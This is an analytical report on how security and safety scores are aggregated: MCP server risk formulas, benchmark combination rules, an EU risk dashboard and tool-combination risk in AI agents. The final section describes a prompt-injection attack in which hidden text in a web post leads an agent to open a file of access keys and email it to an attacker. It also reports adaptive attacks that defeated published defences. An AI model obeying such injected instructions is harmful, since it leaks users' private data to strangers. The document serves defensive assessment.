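Zhang, Hassan and colleagues (2017), in *The Use of Summation to Aggregate Software Metrics*, ran a much larger experiment with 255 open-source projects and 11 rules. They trained more than 12 million models on four tasks, each on a random sample of files, and tested each model on the files outside its sample. The next table gives the percentage of projects in which each rule matched the best result or came reasonably close. Several rules can do so in the same project, so the percentages don't add up to 100%.

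| What the model had to predict | Total | Average | Median | All 11 rules together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a file has bugs | 11% | 7% | 8% | 40% |
| Which files have the most bugs | 56% | 13% | 11% | 60% |
| How many bugs a file has | 99% | 87% | 82% | 97% |
| Which files to inspect first to find the most bugs per line read | 31% | 69% | 71% | 16% |

Totals predicted the number of bugs in a file well. They did badly when the aim was to find as many bugs as possible in limited reading time, because a large file may contain many bugs but also takes longer to read. Averages and medians did much better at that task.

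Zhang and colleagues found that combining all the rules clearly helped predict whether a file has bugs, while Abou Assi found no benefit. Their different methods may explain this. For this task, Zhang and colleagues used random forests, which combine many decision trees and can pick up complicated patterns, while Abou Assi used a simpler kind of regression on far fewer projects.

Both experiments predicted ordinary bugs in files, not attacks on whole systems, so they can't show which rule is best for security. But Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the best rule depends on the decision. A buyer who wants to know how many flaws a server is likely to contain might use a total, while a security team with two days for code review might do better with flaws per thousand lines.

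### How MCP-in-SoS combines severity and number

Kumar and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both averages and totals when they scored MCP servers.

They selected servers that had more than 100 stars, or bookmarks from users, on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Their analysers identified 51 classes of weakness in these servers. For each class, they calculated a risk index by multiplying five numbers:

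- how likely an attack of this type is to succeed
- how likely an attacker is to exploit the weakness
- the number of stages of development at which programmers can introduce it
- the typical severity of the attack
- the number of different consequences it can have

For example, one class of weakness lets users bypass authorisation by changing an identifier in a request. Its numbers are 3, 3, 1, 5 and 3, which multiply to 135. Kumar and colleagues report the indices on a scale where the riskiest class, incorrect permissions for a critical resource, gets 100.

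Some of these choices are questionable. The weakness catalogue has no likelihood of exploitation for 76.4% of its entries, and the attack catalogue has no likelihood for 43.9%. If one number is missing, Kumar and colleagues substitute the other, so the formula squares a single estimate. The number of development stages describes how programmers make a mistake, which has no obvious connection to the chance of an attack.

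The index also treats all weaknesses in a class alike, which Kumar and colleagues acknowledge can understate the risk. Their example is the class of weaknesses that let attackers trick a server into using its own privileges for them, which has an index of only 5. Many prompt injections work this way.

To score a server, they take the RMS of the indices of its N findings and multiply it by log₁₀(N + 1). The logarithm limits the influence of servers with huge numbers of findings. On the points of the example servers, the formula gives:

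| | Server A | Server B | Server C | Server D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square | 40 | 5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Number of findings | 1 | 8 | 36 | 180 |
| Score before rescaling | 12.0 | 4.8 | 17.3 | 24.9 |

This formula clearly separates C from D and has no upper limit.

In the real sample, much of the variation in scores came from the number of findings. The RMS was around 30 for 88 of the 191 servers with findings, because the same few classes of weakness dominated most of them. The five most common classes accounted for 75.7% of the 15,962 findings. With an RMS of 30, a server with 10 findings scores 31 and one with 1,000 findings scores 90.

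### When more flaws lower the score

The formula has a serious defect in that adding flaws to a server can lower its score. Server A scores 12.0 with its single critical flaw. Adding three low findings raises the score to 14.0, but adding 20 lowers it to 11.8. Mild findings reduce the RMS, and after the first few, the logarithm grows too slowly to offset the reduction.

For the same reason, repairs can make a server look worse. Fixing all ten medium and all twenty low findings raises C's score from 17.3 to 22.1 and D's from 24.9 to 39.0.

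This could easily happen with real servers. If a server has an RMS of 30 and 84 findings (about the sample average), any additional finding with an index below about 22 lowers its score. Exposure of sensitive information, the second most common class of weakness in the sample, has an index of 16.7. If the developer introduced another leak of this type, the server's score would improve slightly.

Kumar and colleagues also calculate the plain sum of the indices, which they call exposure and use to compare parts of the servers. This sum never falls when a scanner adds a finding. The logarithm of 1 plus the sum would never fall either, and it would limit the influence of very large servers. For the example points, the logarithm gives 3.7 for A and B, 5.4 for C and 7.0 for D. Like any total, it would still depend on the size of the code.

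### Scores that depend on the other servers

To rescale the results, Kumar and colleagues take the natural logarithm of each server's score and compare it with the lowest and highest values in the sample:

100 × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Each band covers 20 points. The 31 servers without findings get no score, because their unscaled score would be 0, which has no logarithm.

| Band | Range | Servers | Share of the 191 scored servers |
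|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | 80 to 100 | 35 | 18.3% |
| High | 60 to 80 | 91 | 47.6% |
| Medium | 40 to 60 | 45 | 23.6% |
| Low | 20 to 40 | 19 | 9.9% |
| Very Low | 0 to 20 | 1 | 0.5% |

About 66% of the scored servers, or 57% of all 222 servers, are in the top two bands. Kumar and colleagues conclude that elevated risk is common among open-source MCP servers. The bands are weak evidence for this, because the scaling would give one server a score of 100 even in a sample of very safe servers.

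The lowest band has only one server, which must be the one whose score defined 0. Every other server scored at least 20. Kumar and colleagues took logarithms, which spread out the crowded lower scores but also left one server far below the others. Without that server in the sample, every server that scored from 60 to just under 68 would have dropped out of the High band.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose someone scores example servers A, B, C and D together, then adds a fifth server with a single low finding.

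| | Score among four servers | Score among five servers |
|---|---|---|
| Server A | 56 (Medium) | 84 (Very High) |
| Server B | 0 (Very Low) | 63 (High) |
| Server C | 78 (High) | 92 (Very High) |
| Server D | 100 (Very High) | 100 (Very High) |
| New server | – | 0 (Very Low) |

Server B moves from Very Low to High although its code and findings have not changed. The new server is almost harmless, but adding it pushes the others towards the top of the scale.

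Relative scaling of this kind uses the whole range from 0 to 100, so it helps a team rank its servers today and start with the worst. It is unsuitable for a pass/fail gate, because a server that passed could later fail without any change to its code. It also makes progress hard to track, because the rescaled scores would stay the same if every developer in the sample halved their server's unscaled score.

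The alternative is absolute scaling, which compares each system with fixed reference values. *SecLens* (Halder, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) uses it to rate how well language models find vulnerabilities in code. For example, it scores cost per task as 1 if the task is free and 0 if it costs $0.50 or more. Adding other models to the comparison doesn't change a model's score. However, fixed limits can bring saturation back, because models that cost $0.60 and $6 per task both get 0.

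A publisher of risk scores could avoid both problems by choosing reference values once, from a large sample of servers, and keeping them fixed, as the designers of benchmark thresholds do. The scale would need to have no upper limit, so that a server worse than any in the original sample could score more than 100. When the publisher updated the reference values, it could give the new scale a new version number and rescore old servers for comparison.

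## How AI evaluation results are combined into one safety score

Researchers mostly score the models inside AI tools by running tests instead of scanning for flaws. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method for marking the answers. The result is usually a pass rate, such as the share of dangerous requests a model refuses, or an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that work. Some indices use grades instead. To produce one safety score, an assessor must combine the results of many benchmarks.

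A scanner lists only the problems it finds, so larger systems get longer lists. A benchmark gives every model the same tests and records passes as well as failures, so the total and the average rank the models identically, and the size of the system no longer distorts the score. But the score now depends on how many tests of each kind the assessor includes and how hard they are. For example, a model that resists 80% of crude attacks may be less safe than one that resists 60% of sophisticated ones.

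### Four rules on one example

The next table gives invented pass rates, in percent, for three models on four tests.

| | Refuses weapons requests | Refuses cyberattack requests | Refuses manipulation requests | Ignores injected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 99 | 97 | 80 | 44 |
| Model Q | 75 | 75 | 85 | 77 |
| Model R | 90 | 60 | 60 | 90 |

Model P almost never helps with weapons or cyberattacks, but it obeys more than half of the malicious instructions that attackers hide in documents.

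The arithmetic mean adds the four results and divides by four. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the fourth root, which for P is (99 × 97 × 80 × 44)^(1/4) = 76.2. The worst case is the lowest result. The average win rate is the share of the other models that a model beats on each test, averaged over the tests. P beats both other models on the first two tests, one on the third and neither on the fourth, so its win rate is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 62.5%.

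| Rule | Model P | Model Q | Model R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 80.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | P, Q, R |
| Geometric mean | 76.2 | 77.9 | 73.5 | Q, P, R |
| Worst case | 44 | 75 | 60 | Q, R, P |
| Average win rate | 62.5 | 50.0 | 37.5 | P, Q, R |

The arithmetic mean is fully compensatory, because a point gained on any test makes up for a point lost on any other. The geometric mean is only partly compensatory, because a point gained on a weaker test raises it more. Adding a point to P's lowest score, 44, raises the geometric mean about 2.25 times (99/44) as much as adding a point to its highest, 99. A model that scores 0 on any test gets 0 overall.

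Scoring a model by its worst result prevents good results from offsetting bad ones, but it ignores most of the evidence. P's refusal rate for weapons requests could fall from 99% to 45% without changing its score. An additional test can lower the score but never raise it, so a model that takes more tests tends to look less safe.

As a compromise, an assessor could set a gate, such as requiring at least 60% on every test, and then rank the models that pass by their mean. P would fail, and Q would rank above R. Gates need enough questions to be reliable. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes gates that compare the limit with a cautious upper estimate of the error rate instead of the observed rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model that passes 100 out of 100 randomly chosen questions could still have a true failure rate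 of about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 questions without a failure.

### What the weights mean

Statisticians have long faced the same choices with composite indicators, which combine several measures of, for example, a country's development into one figure. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) warns that the weights in a weighted average determine how much of a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another, although people often read them as measures of importance. If weapons have a weight of 2 and manipulation a weight of 1, a gain of two points on manipulation makes up for a loss of one point on weapons. The UN's Human Development Index, which covers health, education and income, changed from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010, so a poor result in one of the three now lowers the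 index more than it did before.

Current safety indices still let high scores make up for low ones to a large extent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies in six domains. Seven reviewers grade each company, deciding for themselves how much each piece of evidence counts, and the institute averages their assessments. Anthropic has the highest overall grade, a C+, although it gets only a D+ for existential safety, which covers strategy and research for preventing catastrophes from very advanced AI. Its B+ for information sharing and B for governance help offset the D+.

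If the institute graded each company by its worst domain instead, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. These grades would make the weakness in existential safety obvious, but they would also saturate at the bottom. Meta and Mistral would both get an F, even though Meta's overall score is four times Mistral's (1.32 against 0.33 on a scale up to 4.3).

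Giving every benchmark the same weight is still a choice of weights, because if several benchmarks measure the same thing, it counts more than once in the score. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of up to 192 models to eight safety benchmarks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both measure refusal of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which measures whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous.

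A plain average therefore counts refusal several times and hides the loss of helpfulness on harmless requests. Suppose a more cautious version of a model gains 10 points on each of three refusal benchmarks and loses 20 on one benchmark of harmless requests. The model's average rises by 2.5 points, even if most of the change is indiscriminate refusal.

### Rankings that change when a new model arrives

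Average win rate has a different weakness. Suppose an assessor adds model S, with pass rates of 50, 50, 82 and 60 on the four tests. S has by far the lowest mean, at 60.5, and the other models' pass rates are unchanged.

| | Win rate among three models | Win rate among four models |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| Model Q | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Model R | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Model S | – | 25.0% |

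Adding S moves Q ahead of P, because both beat S on the first two tests but only Q beats it on the last two. This is worse than the problem with the rescaled MCP server scores in the last section, where adding a server moved the others into different bands but left their order unchanged.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same effect in real data. They ranked 15 models on a school history test by averaging each model's rank for accuracy, speed and brevity, a rule that gives the same order as average win rate. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others but faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. This moved GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects they examined.

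Ranking each pair of models by which one wins on most of the criteria prevents other models from affecting the result, but the rankings can form a circle. In the subject of formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three criteria, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues found circles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. With at least three models and two criteria, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

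- It produces a consistent ranking whatever the criteria's rankings are.
- If every criterion puts one model above another, so does the result.
- No single criterion always decides the result.
- The order of two models depends only on how the criteria rank those two.

Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but those found in practice may be easier to combine. For example, majority voting works if the models can be arranged in a single line so that each criterion's ranking falls steadily on both sides of its top-ranked model. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and criteria, and 1,426 of them had this structure in all 57 subjects.

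An assessor can also avoid the problem by using the results themselves instead of the rankings. The arithmetic means of P and Q stay at 80 and 78 regardless of which others are tested. However, this method treats a point on one test as worth a fixed number of points on another. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) found that the rankings on two language benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, depended on the rule used to combine the results. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) found an advantage to average win rate, which was the hardest of four rules for a developer to manipulate by training a model on the test questions.

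### Estimating difficulty and ability together

All four rules in the example treat a pass on an easy question like a pass on a hard one. Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each model. In the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, the chance that a model passes a question is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

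where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is a slope, which determines how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

Suppose every slope is 1. A model with an ability of 1 passes 73% of questions with a difficulty of 0. A second model has taken only a harder test, with a difficulty of 2, and passed 50% of it, so its ability is 2. Its pass rate is lower, but it would pass about 88% of the questions the first model took. The method can therefore compare models that took different tests, as long as enough other models have taken overlapping sets of tests.

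A question's average failure rate can't measure its difficulty, because the rate depends on which models answered it. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) makes this point about studies that use failure rates to measure difficulty. An easy question has a high failure rate if only weak models have tried it.

The extra mathematics changes less when every model answers every question. If all slopes are equal, the estimated abilities rank the models by total passes, so the ranking is the same as with the arithmetic mean. If slopes differ, each pass counts in proportion to the question's slope. In the example, suppose each test has 100 questions and those on injected instructions have twice the slope of the rest. The weighted averages are then 72.8 for P, 77.8 for Q and 78.0 for R, which reverses the order of the three models.

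Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that slopes varied about tenfold within every benchmark. A steep slope means only that a question separates more able models from less able ones. If almost every model refuses to help with a nerve agent, that question has little influence on the ranking, even though failing it could be the most dangerous failure. Assessing harm therefore requires separate weights or a gate for such questions.

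Item response models can also show whether a single score makes sense. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one underlying ability explained 47% of the variation between AI models across the eight benchmarks, while three explained 77%. They named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. They recommend reporting such abilities separately, but acknowledge that the data don't clearly show whether there are two or three.

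*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar formula to whole benchmarks of general ability instead of single questions. It puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, so models too capable for an old benchmark can still be compared with their predecessors. Like a single safety score, the method assumes that one number can describe a model. The assumption held fairly well for benchmarks with plenty of data, but Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

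### When the tests run out and when the rule hides failures

Test scores can saturate either because every model passes all the questions or because the rule for combining results hides the questions that models fail.

If every AI model passes every question every time, no scoring rule can separate them, and the assessor needs harder questions. Item response models don't remove this need. The information a question gives about an AI model's ability is a² × P × (1 − P), where P is the chance of passing and a measures how steeply that chance rises with ability. A question that an AI model passes 98% of the time therefore gives about one thirteenth as much information as an equally steep one that it passes half the time. If an AI model passes everything, its answers alone set no upper limit on its ability.

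If the rule hides the failures, the assessor can find them again in the existing answers. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, show how much difference this can make. The benchmark has 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The researchers marked the answers of 18 models in three ways:

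- **Single attempt:** the share of correct answers on one try. The five best models got 96% to 98%.
- **At least one success:** the model needs only one success among repeated attempts at a family. All five got 100%.
- **Consistent success:** the model must succeed across repeated attempts and variants. The five averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The strictest rule spreads the five models' scores over 12 points instead of 2. Much of the drop in scores is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time if its errors are independent. A small difference between two models on single attempts therefore becomes larger under the strictest rule.

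Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This makes failures more common than in an ordinary sample, so the 86% is not an estimate of how reliable these models are on easy questions in general.

The benchmark tests perception and reasoning, not safety, but safety assessors face the same choice of rule for combining results. An attacker who fails once can try again. If a model refuses a dangerous request 98% of the time and its answers are independent, the chance of 50 refusals in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Despite the high refusal rate, an attacker who tries 50 times therefore has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

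### The EU Code of Practice dashboard

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dashboard that grades models on these risks. The dashboard comes from the research group EuroSafeAI and several universities, not from the EU. Users can change the rule for combining results and see how the grades change.

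The team took 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks. Because models may have seen the published questions in training, the score excludes answers to the original wording. It uses answers to reworded versions and to realistic scenarios, where a model gets the same request while doing a job, along with instructions, documents and some pressure to comply. A human rater checked 96 rewritten questions and found that 83% still tested the same harm.

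The mean includes the scores for all these versions. The worst-case rule keeps only the lowest score for each question, and the dashboard then averages those scores across questions. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. The grades in the next table come from applying the dashboard's fifteen bands, each about 6.7 points wide, to the published scores.

| Model | Mean | Worst case | Change in grade |
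|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.85 | 73.09 | A to B |
| GPT-5.6 Luna Pro | 85.64 | 68.49 | A− to B |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 50.28 | B to C |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.42 | 35.83 | B to D+ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.25 | 30.79 | B− to D |

All 18 models score lower under the worst-case rule than under the mean, by 14.8 to 36.6 points, or two to five grades. Gemma and Llama look equally safe under the mean, but their worst-case scores differ by more than 14 points because rewording a question is much more likely to get a harmful answer from Llama.

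The models' order changes far less than their grades. Only five of the 153 pairs of models swap places. Someone picking the safest model would therefore make much the same choice under either rule, but someone who requires at least a B would accept 13 models under the mean and only 3 under the worst case.

A company's overall score is the plain average of its scores for the four risks. Loss of control has only one graded benchmark and manipulation has eleven, so the loss of control benchmark counts eleven times as much as each manipulation benchmark. Anthropic's overall score is 73.5, a B+, but it would be 66.2, a B−, if every graded benchmark had equal weight.

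The dashboard also measures how often models refuse legitimate security questions, but leaves this out of the grades. Mistral's models answer 98.8% of these questions and Anthropic's 54.6%, almost the reverse of their places in the cyberattack ranking. Averaging this result in with the others would be a poor remedy, because it would raise Mistral's cyberattack score from 10.2 to 32.4 without making its models any less willing to help attackers.

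A third setting takes account of what a model is able to do. It combines the safety score s with a capability score c from an outside index:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w.

This is a weighted geometric mean, and the user sets the weight w between 0 and 1. Emmerson and colleagues say that ratings and order can change substantially, but give no figures. The next table shows the effect on two invented models.

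| Capability weight w | Capable, careful model (s = 88, c = 60) | Weak, careless model (s = 45, c = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 72 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 59 | 60 |

At a weight of 0.5, the careful model has lost five grades and falls just behind the careless one. This ranking could be right, since a weak model's help may be worth little to an attacker. But the formula fails at the extremes. A model that agrees to every harmful request but cannot carry out any of them has s = 0 and c = 0. It gets 0, the worst possible score, at any weight below 1, even though it poses no danger of this kind. Serious harm requires both willingness and ability, so a formula such as 100 − (100 − s) × c / 100, which gives this model 100, would fit better.

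### The case for a single figure

Defenders of single scores can reply that few people will read the results of 19 benchmarks. Journalists, officials and buyers need something they can compare at a glance, and without an official figure they may rely on the favourable results a company chooses to publish.

The dashboard's user survey partly supports this reply. Of 21 participants, 20 said they understood what the score represents. But only 10 said they understood what it does not represent, and 12 said the dashboard made clear that one score isn't enough to call an organisation safe. The sample was small and participants rated their own understanding, so the true figures could be lower.

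The missing context can change a decision. xAI ranks third of nine companies on the dashboard, with a C+, but seventh in the Future of Life Institute's index, with an F. The dashboard tests how models respond to requests, while the index mostly examines what companies do, such as how they assess risks and protect whistleblowers. A reader who sees only one of these grades, labeled "safety", could easily mistake it for the other. Printing the weakest category next to the overall grade, as in "C+ overall, D+ for existential safety", would add one line and show readers which area to check first.

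## Risk that lies in combinations of tools

Agent E, the last of the five example systems, has no findings, so every rule that combines findings rates it as safe. Its capped sum, union and intensity are all 0, and MCPScanner's rule gives it a perfect 100. Yet a stranger with no access to the agent's computer could use it to steal a private file.

### How three sound tools allow a theft

Agent E can read private files, read web pages written by strangers, and send messages. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, describe an attack on an agent with similar tools:

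1. The attacker publishes a social media post about a security conference. Hidden text in the post tells any AI assistant to run a "routine diagnostic".
2. The user asks the agent for recent posts about the conference, and the agent retrieves this one.
3. The model takes the hidden text for an instruction and opens a configuration file that contains access keys.
4. The agent emails the file to the attacker.

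Each tool works as its developer intended. The theft is possible because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from others. The attack fails if any one of the three abilities is missing.

Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers and found 1,062 (8.7%) that an attacker could use in such a theft. These tools were on 370 of the servers (27.2%). Because users often connect several servers to one agent, the necessary tools don't have to come from the same server.

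### Rules that name the combination

Willison (2025) coined the best-known name for this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, which warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A single tool can have more than one of these properties. An email reader provides both private data and untrusted text, since anyone can send an email. A tool that loads web pages can also send data out in the addresses it requests. GitHub's MCP server had all three properties by itself, so a checker has to look for the properties rather than for three separate tools.

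Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely instead of relying on products that filter out malicious instructions. Later evidence supports this advice. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) reports that a team including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

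Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta shows how an email assistant could meet the rule by restricting any one of the properties.

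| Restricted property | How the email assistant works |
|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads emails only from trusted senders |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment with no sensitive data |
| Changing state or communicating | It sends emails only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft |

The rule is a gate, so agent E fails it however clean its code is. An agent can also switch configurations during a session. For example, it might search the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. A checker that looks only at the list of installed tools would miss this safeguard.

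Willison welcomed Meta's rule because it also covers actions such as deleting records, while the trifecta covers only data theft. But in a discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, he objected, posting as simonw, that the rule treats untrusted input combined with the ability to change state as safe. An agent that reads strangers' comments and can edit a public website could do harm without access to private data. Meta acknowledges that meeting the rule isn't sufficient protection and that people may approve a warning without reading it.

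### What happens when scanners check pairs

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, tested how often safe skills become risky together. They labelled 1,520 skills from the public registry ClawHub with eight capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network, and defined ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities. Individually, 651 of the skills had no forbidden combination. Those 651 skills form 211,575 pairs, and in 47,075 of them (22.25%) the two skills' pooled capabilities included a forbidden combination.

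Most of these alarms were false. Wang and colleagues sampled 200 matches, 20 for each forbidden combination. Two language models assessed each match, and a person checked and corrected the results. After weighting by how common each combination was, they estimated that 18.2% of the matches were real risks, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3% to 27.4%. The share ranged from 5% to 45% across combinations, so a scanner could remove many false alarms by dropping its least reliable patterns. Even at 18.2%, a scan of single skills would miss about 14,400 real matches, though some of these may come from the same pair because a pair can match several patterns.

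Even a real match doesn't mean an agent will carry out the attack. In one set of trials, researchers openly asked models to download and run a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted at least the download in all 39 trials and the full sequence in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. Models complied most often when no skills were installed, so the model's willingness mattered more than the particular pair of skills. These trials used direct requests, so they don't measure how often a model would obey instructions hidden in a web page.

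*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) found a larger effect from combining skills. In its tests, attacks that almost never worked with single skills succeeded more than 33% of the time when several skills passed data to one another. Confusion about what the user had authorised also raised agents' approval rate for risky actions from 15.7% to 27.0%.

### Why the number of combinations is a problem

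A set of n items has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples.

| Items | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 163 | 13,203 | 708,561 |
| 651 | 211,575 | 45,770,725 |

With this many combinations, even an accurate detector raises many false alarms. The detector in *LatentTriad* (2026) caught 93.0% to 97.2% of attacks that combined skills and wrongly flagged 3.8% to 4.3% of harmless cases. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, checking 13,203 harmless pairs would produce about 528 false alarms.

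*Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a security scan of its library of 163 skills for scientific research. The scan produced 988 findings, of which 449 concerned pairs or groups of skills. The most active rule for such groups, designed for detecting skills with complementary trigger conditions, flagged 301 pairs, largely because their descriptions shared common function words. Another finding listed nearly every skill that reads data as part of one possible leak.

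Rules that look for combinations inside a single skill had similar trouble. Of the 34 critical findings, 28 came from rules that flag a skill for reading an environment variable and making a network call. A skill does both when it reads its own access key and contacts its own service. Kassis and colleagues maintain the library, so they have an interest in dismissing the findings, but they publish both the scan and their reasons. They reviewed an earlier scan and judged none of its 33 critical findings to be genuine, although a less severe finding from a related rule may have been.

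Findings like these can dominate a system score. Even at one point each, 449 findings would take a capped sum to its limit of 100. Scanners can reduce the problem in several ways:

- **Check types of capability instead of tools.** *AgentCap* (2026) analyses the permissions of a customer-service agent with eight capabilities. It needs to check only 28 pairs, of which six are prohibited, however many tools provide those capabilities.
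- **Check the tools that one agent uses together.** The median example workflow in Kassis and colleagues' library names 10 skills, which form 45 pairs instead of 13,203.
- **Report each type of combination once.** An agent with ten tools for each part of the trifecta has 1,000 dangerous triples, but they all describe the same problem.

Checking pairs can also be stricter than necessary. A ban on combining private data with external communication would stop the attack on agent E, but it would also block an agent that never reads untrusted text.

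Flow analysis can remove some false alarms by tracing where data goes. A capability check establishes that a server can read files and use the network, while flow analysis checks whether a file's contents can reach the network call. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) traces requests through MCP servers to sensitive operations, such as running commands, and traces private data or untrusted outside content to the results that a server returns. In agent E, however, data passes through the model between tools. Code analysis can't rule out that the model will copy a file into a message, because no line of code determines whether it does.

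### Attack graphs

In an attack graph, each node is a stage of an attack, such as "the agent is following the attacker's instructions". Each arrow is a step from one stage to another, labeled with the probability that the step succeeds once the attacker has reached the stage before it. A path is a sequence of steps that ends in harm, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

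Suppose agent E has a 20% chance of obeying instructions from a malicious web page within a year. If it does, it has a 50% chance of opening the private file. It can then send the file in a message, which works 60% of the time, or put the contents in a web address and load that address, which works 50% of the time.

- Message path: 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.06
- Web address path: 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05

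Applying the union rule to the two paths gives 1 − 0.94 × 0.95 = 0.107. This is too high, because both paths require the agent to open the file, and the probability of that is only 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. The union rule works only for independent events, and these paths share their first two steps.

The correct method applies the union only to the steps that differ. The chance that at least one way of sending works is 1 − 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.80, so the chance of a theft is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. This assumes that the two ways of sending succeed or fail independently once the file is open. Without that assumption, the chance of a theft could be from 0.06 to 0.10.

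The mistake also distorts decisions about what to fix. Closing the web address path appears to lower the risk from 10.7% to 6%, but the real reduction is from 8% to 6%. Halving the chance that the agent obeys a malicious page would lower the risk to 4%, because both paths depend on it.

Treating paths that share a step as independent makes the risk score saturate when there are many of them. Suppose an agent has 1,000 paths, each with a 0.1% chance of leading to a theft, and all of them begin with the same step, which has a 20% chance of succeeding. Assuming independence gives a 63% chance of a theft, although the true chance can't exceed 20%. An assessor can avoid the error by simulating the whole graph many times and counting how often an attack succeeds.

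Multiplying probabilities along a path can cause the opposite error and understate the risk. Suppose a model obeys each of two malicious instructions 20% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 4% chance that it obeys both. But if a model that has obeyed the first instruction obeys the second 90% of the time, the true chance is 18%. The probability on each arrow must therefore be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

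### Chained vulnerabilities in CVSS

CVSS rates single vulnerabilities, but FIRST's user guide for version 3.1 also explains how to score a chain of them. The assessor lists each vulnerability with its own score, then scores the chain separately. In the guide's example, one flaw, scored 7.8, gives full control of a computer to an attacker who already has a local account. Another, scored 6.3, lets a remote attacker without an account run code with limited effects if a user cooperates.

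An attacker can use the remote flaw to get in and the local flaw to take full control. The assessor therefore combines the remote flaw's ease of attack with the local flaw's impact, which gives the chain a score of 8.8. Using only the highest individual score would give 7.8. Adding the scores would treat two stages of one attack as separate attacks.

This guidance applies only when there are vulnerabilities to chain, and it depends on an assessor noticing that they can be combined. Agent E has no vulnerabilities, so CVSS has no chain to score.

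### Weaknesses that occur in the same server

Kumar and colleagues looked for likely chains by counting which types of weakness occur together in the same MCP server. They sorted weaknesses into four categories: protocol (such as missing authorisation), tool (such as command injection), resource (such as data leaks) and prompt (such as poor checks on inputs).

| Servers with this weakness | Also have this weakness | Share |
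|---|---|---|
| Tool | Protocol | 87% |
| Tool | Resource | 84% |
| Resource | Protocol | 88% |
| Protocol | Resource | 79% |
| Prompt | Resource | 94% |
| Prompt | Protocol | 94% |
| Prompt | Tool | 78% |

They interpret the figures as evidence of multi-stage attacks. For example, missing access control could let an attacker reach a tool that runs injected commands.

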